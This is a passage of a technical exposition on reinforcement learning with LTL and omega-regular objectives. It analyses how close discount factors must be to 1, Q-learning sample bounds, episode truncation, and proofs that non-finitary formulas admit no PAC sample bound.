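x = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − p) x, which gives x = (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζp).

At ζ = 0.99 and p = 0.002, x is about 0.835, so the learner prefers action a, which never satisfies the objective. More training doesn't help, because 0.835 is the correct value for the problem the learner is solving. The error isn't visible in the training record either, where about 83% of the episodes with action a end in a reward, compared with 80% for action b. With p = 0.0002, the figure for action a rises to 98%.

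Setting x equal to 0.8 gives the exact threshold,

ζ = 1/(1 + 4p),

which is 0.9921 for p = 0.002 and 0.9992 for p = 0.0002. The general formula is more cautious. With p = 0.002, the robot takes 500 accepting transitions on average before it falls, and the gap between the two policies is 0.8, so the formula asks for a ζ above 1 − 0.8/500 = 0.9984.

By the same calculation, for any fixed ζ, the learner prefers action a whenever p is below (1 − ζ)/(4ζ). For ζ = 0.9999, this threshold is about 0.000025. The environment has four states and two actions in every case, so no ζ below 1 is high enough for all environments of this size. When the learner makes this mistake, it gives up a satisfaction probability of 0.8 for one of 0.

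Such rare events can occur even in an environment without small transition probabilities, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Suppose the robot falls only after slipping six times in a row, with a probability of 0.1 each time, and returns to the first of six ledge states whenever it doesn't slip. It then takes about 1.1 million accepting transitions on average before it falls, and the threshold for ζ is about 0.9999964. This environment has nine states, and none of its nonzero transition probabilities is below 0.1.

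The example depends on the best policy failing sometimes. If action b reached its loop with certainty, it would have the higher value for every ζ between 0 and 1. In practice, the difference in value can be too small for a learner to detect. Hahn and colleagues tested this on an environment with 41 states in two chains. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component. The other has none until it reaches an accepting component. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each of many values of ζ.

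At low values of ζ, the learner's estimates for the two chains were about equal, so the software treated the chains as tied and mixed them, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At a higher ζ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. A run along a bad chain with k accepting transitions misses the sink with probability ζᵏ, which is how much higher the good chain's value is. For k = 20, this difference is about 0.000001 at ζ = 0.5, 0.12 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.82 at ζ = 0.99.

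### Bounding the loss instead of finding the best policy

The threshold can be needlessly strict. If two policies have satisfaction probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7999, ζ may have to be extremely close to 1 to separate them, although picking the wrong one lowers the satisfaction probability by only 0.0001. A user who can accept a small loss doesn't need the gap δ. The policy with the highest u has a u of at least v*, and its satisfaction probability is at most (1 − ζ) f_max below its u. It therefore loses at most (1 − ζ) f_max compared with the best policy.

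Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, proved a bound of this kind. Their "eventual discounting" is the ζ-biased discount with γ in the role of ζ. For any γ between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest value loses at most

2 log(1/γ) · O_max,

where O is the expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail and O_max is its largest value over all policies. *DeepLTL* (2024) extends the result to a policy trained on a whole distribution of LTL formulas.

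Voloshin and colleagues call their theorem a non-asymptotic guarantee, and it does hold at a fixed γ, but it assumes that the learner has already found the policy with the highest value, so it doesn't bound the number of samples needed. O_max is also as hard to know as f_max. On the ledge with p = 0.002, a run makes 500 accepting visits on average before it fails. At γ = 0.99 the bound is then about 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 would require a γ of about 0.99995, or about 0.999995 for p = 0.0002.

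The bound also depends on which policies the user allows. O_max is finite for deterministic memoryless policies because there are finitely many of them, but it can be infinite for policies that randomise. Suppose the robot is in a safe accepting loop but has an action that leads to the trap. A policy that takes this action with probability q at each step makes about 1/q accepting visits before it fails, and q can be arbitrarily small. Restricting the bound to deterministic policies keeps O_max finite, and one of these policies is always optimal.

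### The threshold for two discount factors

For the two-discount scheme, in which only accepting states pay (1 − γ_B per visit), the proof by Bozkurt and colleagues bounds a policy's value from both sides:

1. Suppose a run in an accepting bottom component takes n steps on average between two visits to the same accepting state. The value w of that state is then at least (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ w, and solving for w gives w ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ). Other accepting states along the way can only increase w.
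2. Before a successful run reaches such a state, it takes some number of steps, m on average. Discounting over these steps multiplies the value by at least γᵐ.
3. A run that fails can collect rewards only until it enters a rejecting bottom component. If this takes m′ steps on average, such runs earn at most 1 − γ_B^m′ on average.

The proof can use average times because γˣ is a convex function of x, so the average of γˣ is at least γ raised to the average of x. If w now stands for the lowest value among the accepting states in step 1, the three steps give

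γᵐ w v ≤ value ≤ v + (1 − γ_B^m′)(1 − v).

Both sides approach v if γ_B approaches 1 and γ does so much faster, as the scheme requires.

In the sink scheme, the surrogate can only overestimate a policy. Here the error can go in either direction, so the surrogate may underestimate the best policy and overestimate another. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require the error of every policy to be less than half the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. The threshold then depends on this difference and on three average times, n, m and m′, for every policy, all of which depend on the transition probabilities.

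### A policy that always succeeds and still loses

The ledge shows how the learner can overestimate a policy that fails. With two discount factors, it can also underestimate one that succeeds. Take γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, and suppose a policy always satisfies the objective but takes 1,000 non-accepting steps between visits to its accepting state. Its value is

(1 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.50.

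A second policy has a 0.6 chance of reaching a state that is accepting at every step, and otherwise fails. Its value is about 0.6, so the learner prefers it to the slow policy that never fails. With γ_B unchanged, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999932 to reverse this preference. If the slow policy took 10,000 steps between visits to accepting states, 1 − γ would have to be ten times smaller.

Lowering γ_B alone raises the value of the slow policy, but it also raises the value of policies with many transient accepting states, such as the one that chooses the ledge. The table shows the values of both policies with γ fixed at 0.99999.

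| γ_B | Slow policy (always succeeds) | Ledge with p = 0.002 (always fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The learner chooses the ledge in every row, and would do so for any other γ_B. Over 1,000 steps, the discount multiplies all later rewards by 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99, which lowers the value as much as a 1% risk of failure per lap. The ledge's risk is only 0.2% per visit, so it has the higher value. To change the learner's choice here, γ has to exceed about 0.999998.

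This also affects anyone who trains with the ζ-biased discount. Q-learning needs an extra discount on ordinary steps, and with that discount, a policy that succeeds with certainty can rank below one that always fails.

Many papers allow γ to be exactly 1, so that waiting does not reduce the value. Xuan, Bozkurt and Pajic (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the Bellman equation can then have several solutions even if γ_B stays below 1, as in the example of the robot in the corner. Requiring a value of 0 for all states in rejecting bottom components makes the solution unique, but a model-free learner doesn't know which states those are.

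### Blackwell discount factors

For ordinary rewards and a single constant discount factor, the question of how close to 1 the factor must be is much older. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal, and it also maximises the average reward per step.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also Blackwell-optimal. It exists because a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for all γ or equal at only finitely many points. There are finitely many policies, so their ranking stops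 changing once γ passes the last of these points below 1.

Many papers confuse this number with a smaller one, the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions whose discounted values are

1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The first action is Blackwell-optimal and is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. At γ = 3/4, however, the third action also has a value of 1. A learner using this γ could return the third action, which is worse for every higher γ, so the Blackwell discount factor here is 3/4 rather than 1/2.

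The best policy can change arbitrarily many times as γ increases. For any even number of chosen discount factors, there is an environment with two policies whose ranking reverses at each one. Even if a user raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 and gets the same policy, the threshold may still be higher than both values.

These results don't apply directly to omega-regular objectives, because with a fixed reward for each accepting transition, a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises how often accepting transitions occur, not the probability of satisfying the objective. They are more closely related to the ζ-biased discount, where ζ is an ordinary discount factor if time is measured in accepting transitions instead of steps. On that timescale, a successful run earns 1 per unit of time forever and a failed run earns nothing after some point, so the average reward is the satisfaction probability. The threshold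 for ζ thus corresponds to the discount factor above which discounted learning maximises the average reward, which is never higher than the Blackwell discount factor.

### What a computable threshold costs

This literature, unlike the proofs for omega-regular objectives, contains bounds that a user can calculate in advance. They require all transition probabilities to be multiples of 1/M for a known integer M. The difference between two policies' values then leads to a polynomial with integer coefficients of limited size, and any roots of such a polynomial other than 1 can't be arbitrarily close to 1.

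Bounds on how close the discount factor γ must be to one have improved quickly. For an environment with four states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formula of Grand-Clément and Petrik guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy if 1 − γ is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁹². *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) raised this limit to about 9 × 10⁻¹². *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) raised it to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999975, a value that people use in practice.

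Allamigeon and colleagues made two changes. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough to tell whether a policy is optimal, and they work with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ instead of γ. The polynomials then have a degree of at most n − 1 for n states, and a classical bound by Cauchy keeps their positive roots away from 0. For whole-number rewards between −W and W, the result is

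1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where ρ is the interest rate at the Blackwell discount factor and C is the binomial coefficient.

This grows exponentially with the number of states, and no better proof can avoid that. In an environment equivalent to one that Allamigeon and colleagues describe, an agent can stay where it is for zero reward or accept a reward of −1 to try to climb a ladder. The climb takes n − 1 successful steps, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Climbing is better in the long run but takes about Mⁿ⁻¹ attempts, so a discounted learner starts to climb only when 1/ρ is about that large.

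The ladder causes the same problem for omega-regular objectives. If an accepting loop is at the top of a six-step ladder and each step succeeds with probability 0.1, a robot that keeps trying reaches the loop with probability 1, after about 1.1 million moves on average. With γ = 0.99999, the two-discount scheme values this policy at about 0.08, so it ranks well below a policy that succeeds quickly but only with probability 0.6.

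For an environment the size of the simplified nursery task, with 60 product states and probabilities in tenths, the formula of Allamigeon and colleagues gives a 1 − γ of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Some environments of this size do need a 1 − γ below 10⁻⁵⁹. Randomness is much of the reason these values are so small. If every action has only one possible outcome, a 1/(1 − γ) of 8Wn³ is enough to maximise the average reward, according to a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that Allamigeon and colleagues cite. For 60 states and W = 1, that is about 1.7 million.

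Knowing M also gives a number for the sink scheme, by a cruder argument. The satisfaction probability of a memoryless policy is the solution of a set of linear equations, and it is a fraction whose denominator is at most Mⁿ. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/M²ⁿ, so δ is at least that large. From any state, a run also has a chance of at least 1/Mⁿ of entering a bottom component within n steps, so f_max is at most nMⁿ. The condition (1 − ζ) f_max < δ therefore holds whenever

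1 − ζ < 1/(n M³ⁿ).

For the nursery task, 1 − ζ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸². The robot needs 1/(1 − ζ) laps on average to earn a single reward, so nobody could train with such a value.

As Allamigeon and colleagues note, no bound is possible without some limit on the precision of the probabilities. The same is true for ζ in the ledge example, where the threshold approaches 1 as p approaches 0. Someone who wrote the simulator may know M, but no one can determine it from samples alone. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1000001 produce practically the same data for trillions of steps, although M is 10 for the first and ten million for the second.

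## How many samples the learner needs at a fixed discount factor

Once a user fixes ζ and γ, whether or not they are above the threshold, the surrogate objective is an ordinary discounted problem, and researchers have proved how many samples Q-learning needs to solve such problems. But the number grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), and the faithful reward schemes need a γ close to 1.

### What the convergence theorem requires

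Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh published a convergence proof for Q-learning in 1994, and Bozkurt and colleagues rely on it for their two-discount scheme. For a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the theorem has two conditions:

- The learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

The first half of the second condition lets the estimates move as far as necessary, and the second half makes the noise in the samples average out. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating around the true values.

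These conditions allow extremely slow learning. Suppose the robot in the corner has only one action, which keeps it there and earns nothing, and its value estimate starts at 1. The true value is 0. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (1 − γ)α, where α is the step size. If α is 1/t at the t-th update, the estimate after n updates is about n^−(1−γ), so halving it takes about 2^(1/(1−γ)) updates. If α is 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), the estimate is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), and halving it takes 1/(1 − γ) updates.

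| γ | Updates to halve the error with α = 1/t | With α = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ | 100 |
| 0.99999 | about 10^30,103 | 100,000 |

Both step sizes satisfy the theorem. Nothing in this example is random, so the whole difference comes from the step sizes.

### Known rates

Most finite-sample results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the learner picks. The "reset" and "step" functions provide less, because with them the learner must reach a state before sampling from it. In each round, the learner draws one sample for every state-action pair and updates all its estimates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values can reach 1/(1 − γ). The aim is for every estimate to be within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Below, SA is the number of state-action pairs, and the rates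 omit constant and logarithmic factors.

For step sizes of 1/t, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved a bound with the same exponential factor, 2^(1/(1−γ)), as the corner example. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) showed that Q-learning needs only about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples if the step sizes either shrink roughly like 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) or stay constant at about (1 − γ)³ε². The constant step size is hard to use when γ is very close to 1. For γ = 0.99999 and ε = 0.05, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a change that small to an estimate near 1 is lost to rounding in double-precision arithmetic.

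Li and colleagues also proved that the fourth power is unavoidable for Q-learning with step sizes of these two types. Their example has four states, and in one of them the agent chooses between two identical actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 and has a small chance of leading to a dead end. Q-learning uses the larger of two noisy estimates, which is too high on average, and each update carries this error into the next one. If every state has only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the third power is enough.

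The third power is also the best possible worst-case rate for any method. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled this rate up to a constant factor for methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. Their method estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated MDP, so it isn't model-free. Unlike most bounds of this type, theirs has explicit constants. The method needs 37² · log(16SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair.

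Li and colleagues cite a model-free method, a variant of Q-learning with less noisy updates, that reaches the third power of 1/(1 − γ) for ε below 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still consider it an open question whether model-free methods can be optimal for all accuracies and sample sizes without giving up their memory advantage. Plain Q-learning cannot avoid the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), and *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same factor in its bound for environments whose transition probabilities may shift.

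Without a generative model, the learner can only sample the states it visits. Li and colleagues give a bound for a single long trajectory under a fixed policy. Their bound also depends on μ, the long-run fraction of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair, and on the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps after which the learner's current state depends little on where it started.

| Method | Samples needed | Source of the samples |
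|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, step size 1/t (Even-Dar and Mansour) | 2^(1/(1−γ)) · SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Generative model |
| Q-learning, better step sizes (Li and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Generative model |
| Q-learning, constant step size (Li and colleagues) | 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1 − γ)) | One trajectory, fixed policy |
| Solving an estimated MDP (Zurek and Chen) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | Generative model |

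The trajectory bound assumes that the policy keeps returning to every pair. A product MDP usually violates this assumption, since a run can't leave the trap or return from the accepting part of an LDBA to the initial part. Some pairs then have a long-run share of 0, and the bound is infinite. Restarting the robot brings it back to these pairs, but the theorem doesn't cover restarts. Even with restarts, μ can be tiny. If reaching a pair takes ten correct moves in a row, and the robot picks among four moves at random, it reaches the pair about once in a million attempts.

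In practice, the learner rarely follows a fixed policy. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave the first high-probability sample bounds for plain Q-learning with this kind of exploration in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. For one exploration rule, they bound the total regret after N steps by roughly N^(9/10). The bound on the average regret per step falls like N^(−1/10), so reducing it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many steps. They also assume that the learner can always get back to every state.

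### From accurate values to a good policy

Accurate estimates don't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the robot is next to a cell where it can stay forever and take an accepting transition at every step. Entering the cell is worth almost 1. Waiting for one step and then entering is worth γ times as much, which is only 0.00001 less if γ is 0.99999. If small errors reverse the order of these two estimates, the policy that picks the higher one waits at every step and never enters the cell, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

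If every estimate is within ε of its true value, the policy that picks the highest estimate can lose up to 2ε at each step and 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. To guarantee a policy within η of the best, ε must therefore be about η(1 − γ)/2. Substituting this ε into the bound of Li and colleagues raises the number of samples to the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁶η²). Zurek and Chen avoid this increase because they prove their bound directly for the policy's value.

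### A conditional guarantee for the sink scheme

A sample bound for the surrogate gives a bound on the satisfaction probability if the user knows how far apart the two can be. For the sink scheme, the inequality by Hahn and colleagues provides this link. For a memoryless policy with satisfaction probability v, a probability u of reaching the sink and an average of f transient accepting transitions,

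v ≤ u ≤ v + (1 − ζ) f.

Suppose the learner returns a policy whose u is within η of the highest possible value u*, which is at least v*. Therefore

v ≥ u − (1 − ζ) f ≥ u* − η − (1 − ζ) f ≥ v* − η − (1 − ζ) f.

The loss has two parts, η and the bias (1 − ζ) f, and more samples reduce only η. The bound holds for every ζ, including values below the threshold, and f refers only to the policy that the learner returns. The user doesn't know which policy this will be before training, so they have to use the largest f of any policy.

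The sink scheme has no discount, while the sample bounds need a γ below 1. Discounting every step adds a third term. If a run reaches the sink after τ steps, its reward shrinks from 1 to γ^τ, a loss of at most (1 − γ)τ. Let T be the average of τ under an optimal policy, with runs that never reach the sink counted as 0. If the learner is within η of the best discounted value, then

v ≥ v* − η − (1 − ζ) f − (1 − γ) T.

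### Less bias means more samples

Raising ζ reduces the second term but makes runs take longer to reach the sink, which increases T. If an accepting loop takes L steps per lap, T is about L/(1 − ζ). Keeping both bias terms at or below some number b therefore requires

1 − ζ = b/f and 1 − γ = b²/(f L).

The table shows the result for laps of 20 steps and f = 500, as on the ledge with p = 0.002. The last two columns give the γ-dependent factors in the bounds for Q-learning's estimates and for the best possible method.

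| b | 1 − ζ | 1 − γ | (1 − γ)⁻⁴ | (1 − γ)⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁰ |

Halving the bias b multiplies the factor for Q-learning by 256. Even if f is only 1, b = 0.01 requires 1 − γ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the factor about 10²¹.

Published experiments use far fewer samples. In the smaller of their two experiments, with 80 product states, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ to 0.99999 and ran 100,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, for a total of at most 10⁷ steps. At this γ, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁴ alone is 10²⁰. Episodes in their other experiment, the nursery, could last 1,000 steps, which gives a total of at most 10⁸.

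This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the scheme gives a reward of only 0.01 per accepting state, while the bound allows rewards of up to 1. Rescaling the rewards lowers the requirement for ε = 0.05 from about 4 × 10²² rounds to about 2 × 10¹⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms. A sharper analysis could also use the fact that the return never exceeds 1. But the remaining gap is so large that the worst-case bounds provide no evidence for or against the policy from this run.

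Q-learning can be much faster here than in the worst case because the safe cells in this experiment are absorbing. A robot that has reached one and made the right jump is in an accepting state at every step, so the discount factor is always γ_B = 0.99 and never 0.99999. With a step size of 1, each update closes 1% of the gap between the estimate and the true value of 1, so an estimate that starts at 0 is within 0.01 of the true value after about 460 updates. A user can't count on this speed in a new environment, where accepting states may be thousands of steps apart.

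### Why setting γ to 1 doesn't help

With γ = 1, delaying a reward does not reduce its value, and the third term of the bound disappears. But the sample bounds are infinite at γ = 1, and the Bellman equation, which Q-learning solves by repeated updates, can have wrong solutions.

Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states for the two-discount scheme, with only γ_B below 1. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and another to a non-accepting state, and both of these states loop forever. The equations for their values are

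V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting).

The first equation has only one solution, 1, while every number solves the second. If the estimate for the non-accepting state starts at 2, updates leave it unchanged, and the learner keeps choosing the action that always fails.

By their theorem, the true values for a fixed policy are the only solution if γ is below 1. At γ = 1, they are the only solution that is 0 in every state of a rejecting bottom component. The proof for γ = 1 starts with only the visits to accepting states outside the rejecting components. Each visit multiplies everything that follows by γ_B, so the equations for these states have a single solution. The values of the other states then follow from the accepting state that a run reaches first, if it reaches any.

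*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) shows that this condition holds after every update in dynamic programming, which uses known transition probabilities to update the values. If all values start at 0, the condition holds because a rejecting component has no rewards and no way out, so each update there only averages zeros.

Starting at 0 is not enough for Q-learning, which has to find the policy at the same time. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or take an action "go" that succeeds with probability 0.75. At γ = 1, the equation for staying is

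Q(stay) = max(Q(stay), Q(go)),

and every number from 0.75 upwards solves it. That is why, in the earlier example of the sink scheme without discounting, the estimate for staying never falls again after lucky samples have raised it too high.

The learner can't enforce the uniqueness condition by setting certain states to 0 either, because which states should be 0 depends on the policy it is still looking for. The robot's state has a value of 0 if the policy stays forever, since the state is then a rejecting bottom component, but a value of 0.75 if the policy goes.

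### Cutting episodes short

Training software usually resets the environment after a fixed number of steps H. The effect of the reset depends on how the software handles the step just before it.

If the learner makes an ordinary update, using its estimate for the next state, before it resets the robot, Q-learning still solves the same equation. Estimates carry over from one episode to the next, so they can account for rewards far more than H steps ahead. The reset only changes which states the robot visits. This often helps, because it frees the robot from traps and wrong jumps. But if a state is more than H steps from every starting state, the learner never updates it, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

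If the software instead treats the last state as the end of the run, with a value of 0, the learner solves a different problem, in which only the first H steps count. Take the sink scheme with ζ = 0.99 and H = 100. On a safe loop with 20 steps per lap, the robot completes five laps, so it reaches the sink with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. On the ledge with p = 0.002, every step is an accepting transition, and the robot reaches the sink within 100 steps with probability about 0.58. The learner therefore prefers the ledge, which always fails in the long run. Without the cut at H steps, the safe loop has a value of 1 and the ledge 0.83, so the surrogate ranks them correctly, and the mistake comes from the cut alone.

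With a discount factor γ and returns of at most 1, ending an episode after H steps removes at most γ^H from the value. Keeping this bound below 0.05 at γ = 0.99999 requires episodes of about 300,000 steps.

The shortened problem has a sample bound that a user can calculate in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reports that finding an ε-optimal policy for H steps takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step. This rate applies to the best algorithms for exploring an unknown environment, not to Q-learning with occasional random actions. For the simplified nursery task, with S = 60 product states, A = 4 moves, H = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 10¹¹ episodes for a guarantee that covers only the first 100 steps.

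### Why the order of the limits matters

The proofs let the number of samples n go to infinity first, at a fixed γ, and only then let γ go to 1. The corner example shows what happens if the order changes. With the better step sizes, the robot's estimate after n updates is

1/(1 + (1 − γ)n).

If n goes to infinity first, the estimate goes to 0, the true value, for every γ below 1. If γ goes to 1 first, the estimate stays at its wrong initial value of 1 for every n. If both change together so that (1 − γ)n stays at 1, the estimate is always 0.5.

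With a fixed number of samples, a user therefore can't safely raise γ to get closer to the theorem's conditions. Once γ is high enough, the estimates depend more on their initial values than on the environment. After 1,000 updates per pair, the corner estimate falls to about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 but only to 0.99 at γ = 0.99999.

A learner with a generative model can merge the two limits by working in stages. In each stage, it moves ζ closer to 1, moves γ closer to 1 much faster, and requires a more accurate policy. The sample bound for a stage depends only on SA, γ, the accuracy and the failure probability, so the learner can calculate how long the stage has to last. If the failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The bias and the learning error both go to 0, and since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the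 learner's policy is optimal from some stage on. The user can't tell which stage that is, because it depends on f, T and the gap between the best policy and the next best.

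## Why no sample bound holds for every environment

A learner that works in stages eventually returns only optimal policies, but its user never finds out at which stage this begins. No better algorithm can remove this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues proved that if no fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies an LTL formula, every proposed sample bound for that formula fails in some environment. Their proof uses two small environments that differ only in where a rare transition leads.

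### Which formulas have a bound

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Stay out of the danger zone for the first 100 steps" is finitary, while "never enter the danger zone" is not. According to the theorem, an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in unrestricted environments if and only if it is finitary.

For a finitary formula, the learner runs a finite automaton alongside the environment and receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. This is an ordinary reward problem with H steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so the sample bound may be very large, but a user can calculate it before training.

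The nursery task and FG dock are not finitary. Neither are the earlier control examples, G up, F goal and FG up.

The theorem holds even for learners with advantages that Q-learning lacks: access to a generative model, policies with memory, and unlimited computation. It therefore also applies to learners that build a model of the environment.

### Two environments that produce the same data

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with a red and a green button, and its objective is F dock, "eventually reach the dock". Each press takes effect with probability p and does nothing otherwise. In environment Red, the red button's effect is to open the way to the dock, and the green button's is to drop the robot into a pit it can't leave. In environment Green, the effects are swapped. The best policy in each environment always presses the correct button and reaches the dock with probability 1 for any p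 > 0.

The proof has four steps:

1. Under any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in Red and Green add up to 1. Until a press has an effect, the robot's experience is the same in both, and some press has an effect eventually. If that press is red, the robot reaches the dock in Red and the pit in Green. If it is green, the outcomes are reversed.
2. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments, so for ε below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both.
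3. If no press in the training data had an effect, the data are equally likely in Red and Green. The learner's chance of returning an ε-optimal policy from such data is therefore at most 1/2 in at least one of the two.
4. The probability that N samples contain no effective press is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the environments, the learner thus fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

A PAC guarantee requires this failure probability to be at most δ, which gives

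N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For small p, the right-hand side is about ln(1/(2δ))/p.

| p | Samples for δ = 0.1 | Samples for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.001 | about 1,600 | about 3,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1.6 million | about 3.9 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 1.6 billion | about 3.9 billion |

Most of these sample counts are practical. A learner that watches for an effective press, and guesses if it sees none, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ, so it needs no more samples than the table shows. But the user doesn't know which row applies. Red and Green have three states and two actions for every p, so a bound that depends only on the size of the environment would have to cover every row, and the sample counts have no upper limit.

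Accepting a less accurate policy doesn't reduce the number of samples needed either, since ε doesn't appear in the formula. A user who would settle for a satisfaction probability of 0.6 needs as many samples as one who wants 0.99. A user who would settle for 0.5 needs none, because a robot that picks a button at random for each press reaches the dock half the time in both environments.

Yang and colleagues formally define PAC-learnable to require that the number of samples be polynomial in the size of the environment, 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof rules out every function of these quantities, including exponential ones, which is more than the definition needs.

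### Extending the proof to all other formulas

The argument so far covers only F dock. To extend it, Yang and colleagues introduce "uncommittable words". A run is an uncommittable word if it ends by repeating the same block of observations forever, and if some fixed ending would turn acceptance into rejection, or rejection into acceptance, no matter how many times the block had already occurred.

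| Formula | Block repeated forever | Outcome | Ending that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | Not at the goal | Rejected | Reach the goal |
| G up | Pole upright | Accepted | Pole falls |
| FG dock | In the dock | Accepted | Leave and never return |
| Nursery task | One lap between baby and charger | Accepted | Enter the danger zone |

Red and Green can be rebuilt for any formula that has an uncommittable word. In the nursery, for instance, the hall becomes a lap between baby and charger, with both buttons at one point on it. One button leads, with probability p, to a second room where the robot can repeat the lap safely forever. The other leads, with the same probability, to the danger zone. In the twin environment, the buttons are swapped. The robot eventually leaves the original lap with probability 1, so it meets the objective exactly when it reaches the second room. Every policy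 therefore meets the objective with the same probability as it would satisfy F dock in Red and Green, and the same lower bound applies. The number of states depends on the formula but not on p.

The remaining step is to show that every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable word, using the cycles of a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. Repeating a cycle forever produces either an accepted or a rejected run. If the automaton can move from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one, repeating the accepting cycle forever gives an uncommittable word, because switching to the rejecting cycle and staying there reverses the outcome. The same argument works if the automaton can move from a rejecting cycle to an accepting one.

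If the automaton can't move between accepting and rejecting cycles in either direction, a run's outcome is settled as soon as it reaches any cycle. Every run completes a cycle within as many steps as the automaton has states, so its outcome is settled within a fixed number of steps, and the formula is finitary. This argument uses only the automaton, so it also applies to omega-regular objectives that LTL can't express.

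### A proof for safety objectives

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives, which require a run to stay within a set of safe states. Their proof uses one particular safety objective, so the result is narrower than that of Yang and colleagues, who construct a pair of environments for each formula. But the proof by Alur and colleagues includes a third environment, which makes their result more relevant to someone deciding when to stop training.

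In this third environment, a robot can stay on a ledge or move to a platform, and both are safe forever. This environment has two near-copies. In one, only the platform can give way, with a tiny probability at each step. In the other, only the ledge can. A policy that is near-optimal in one near-copy almost always fails in the other, because even a tiny risk at each step eventually leads to a fall.

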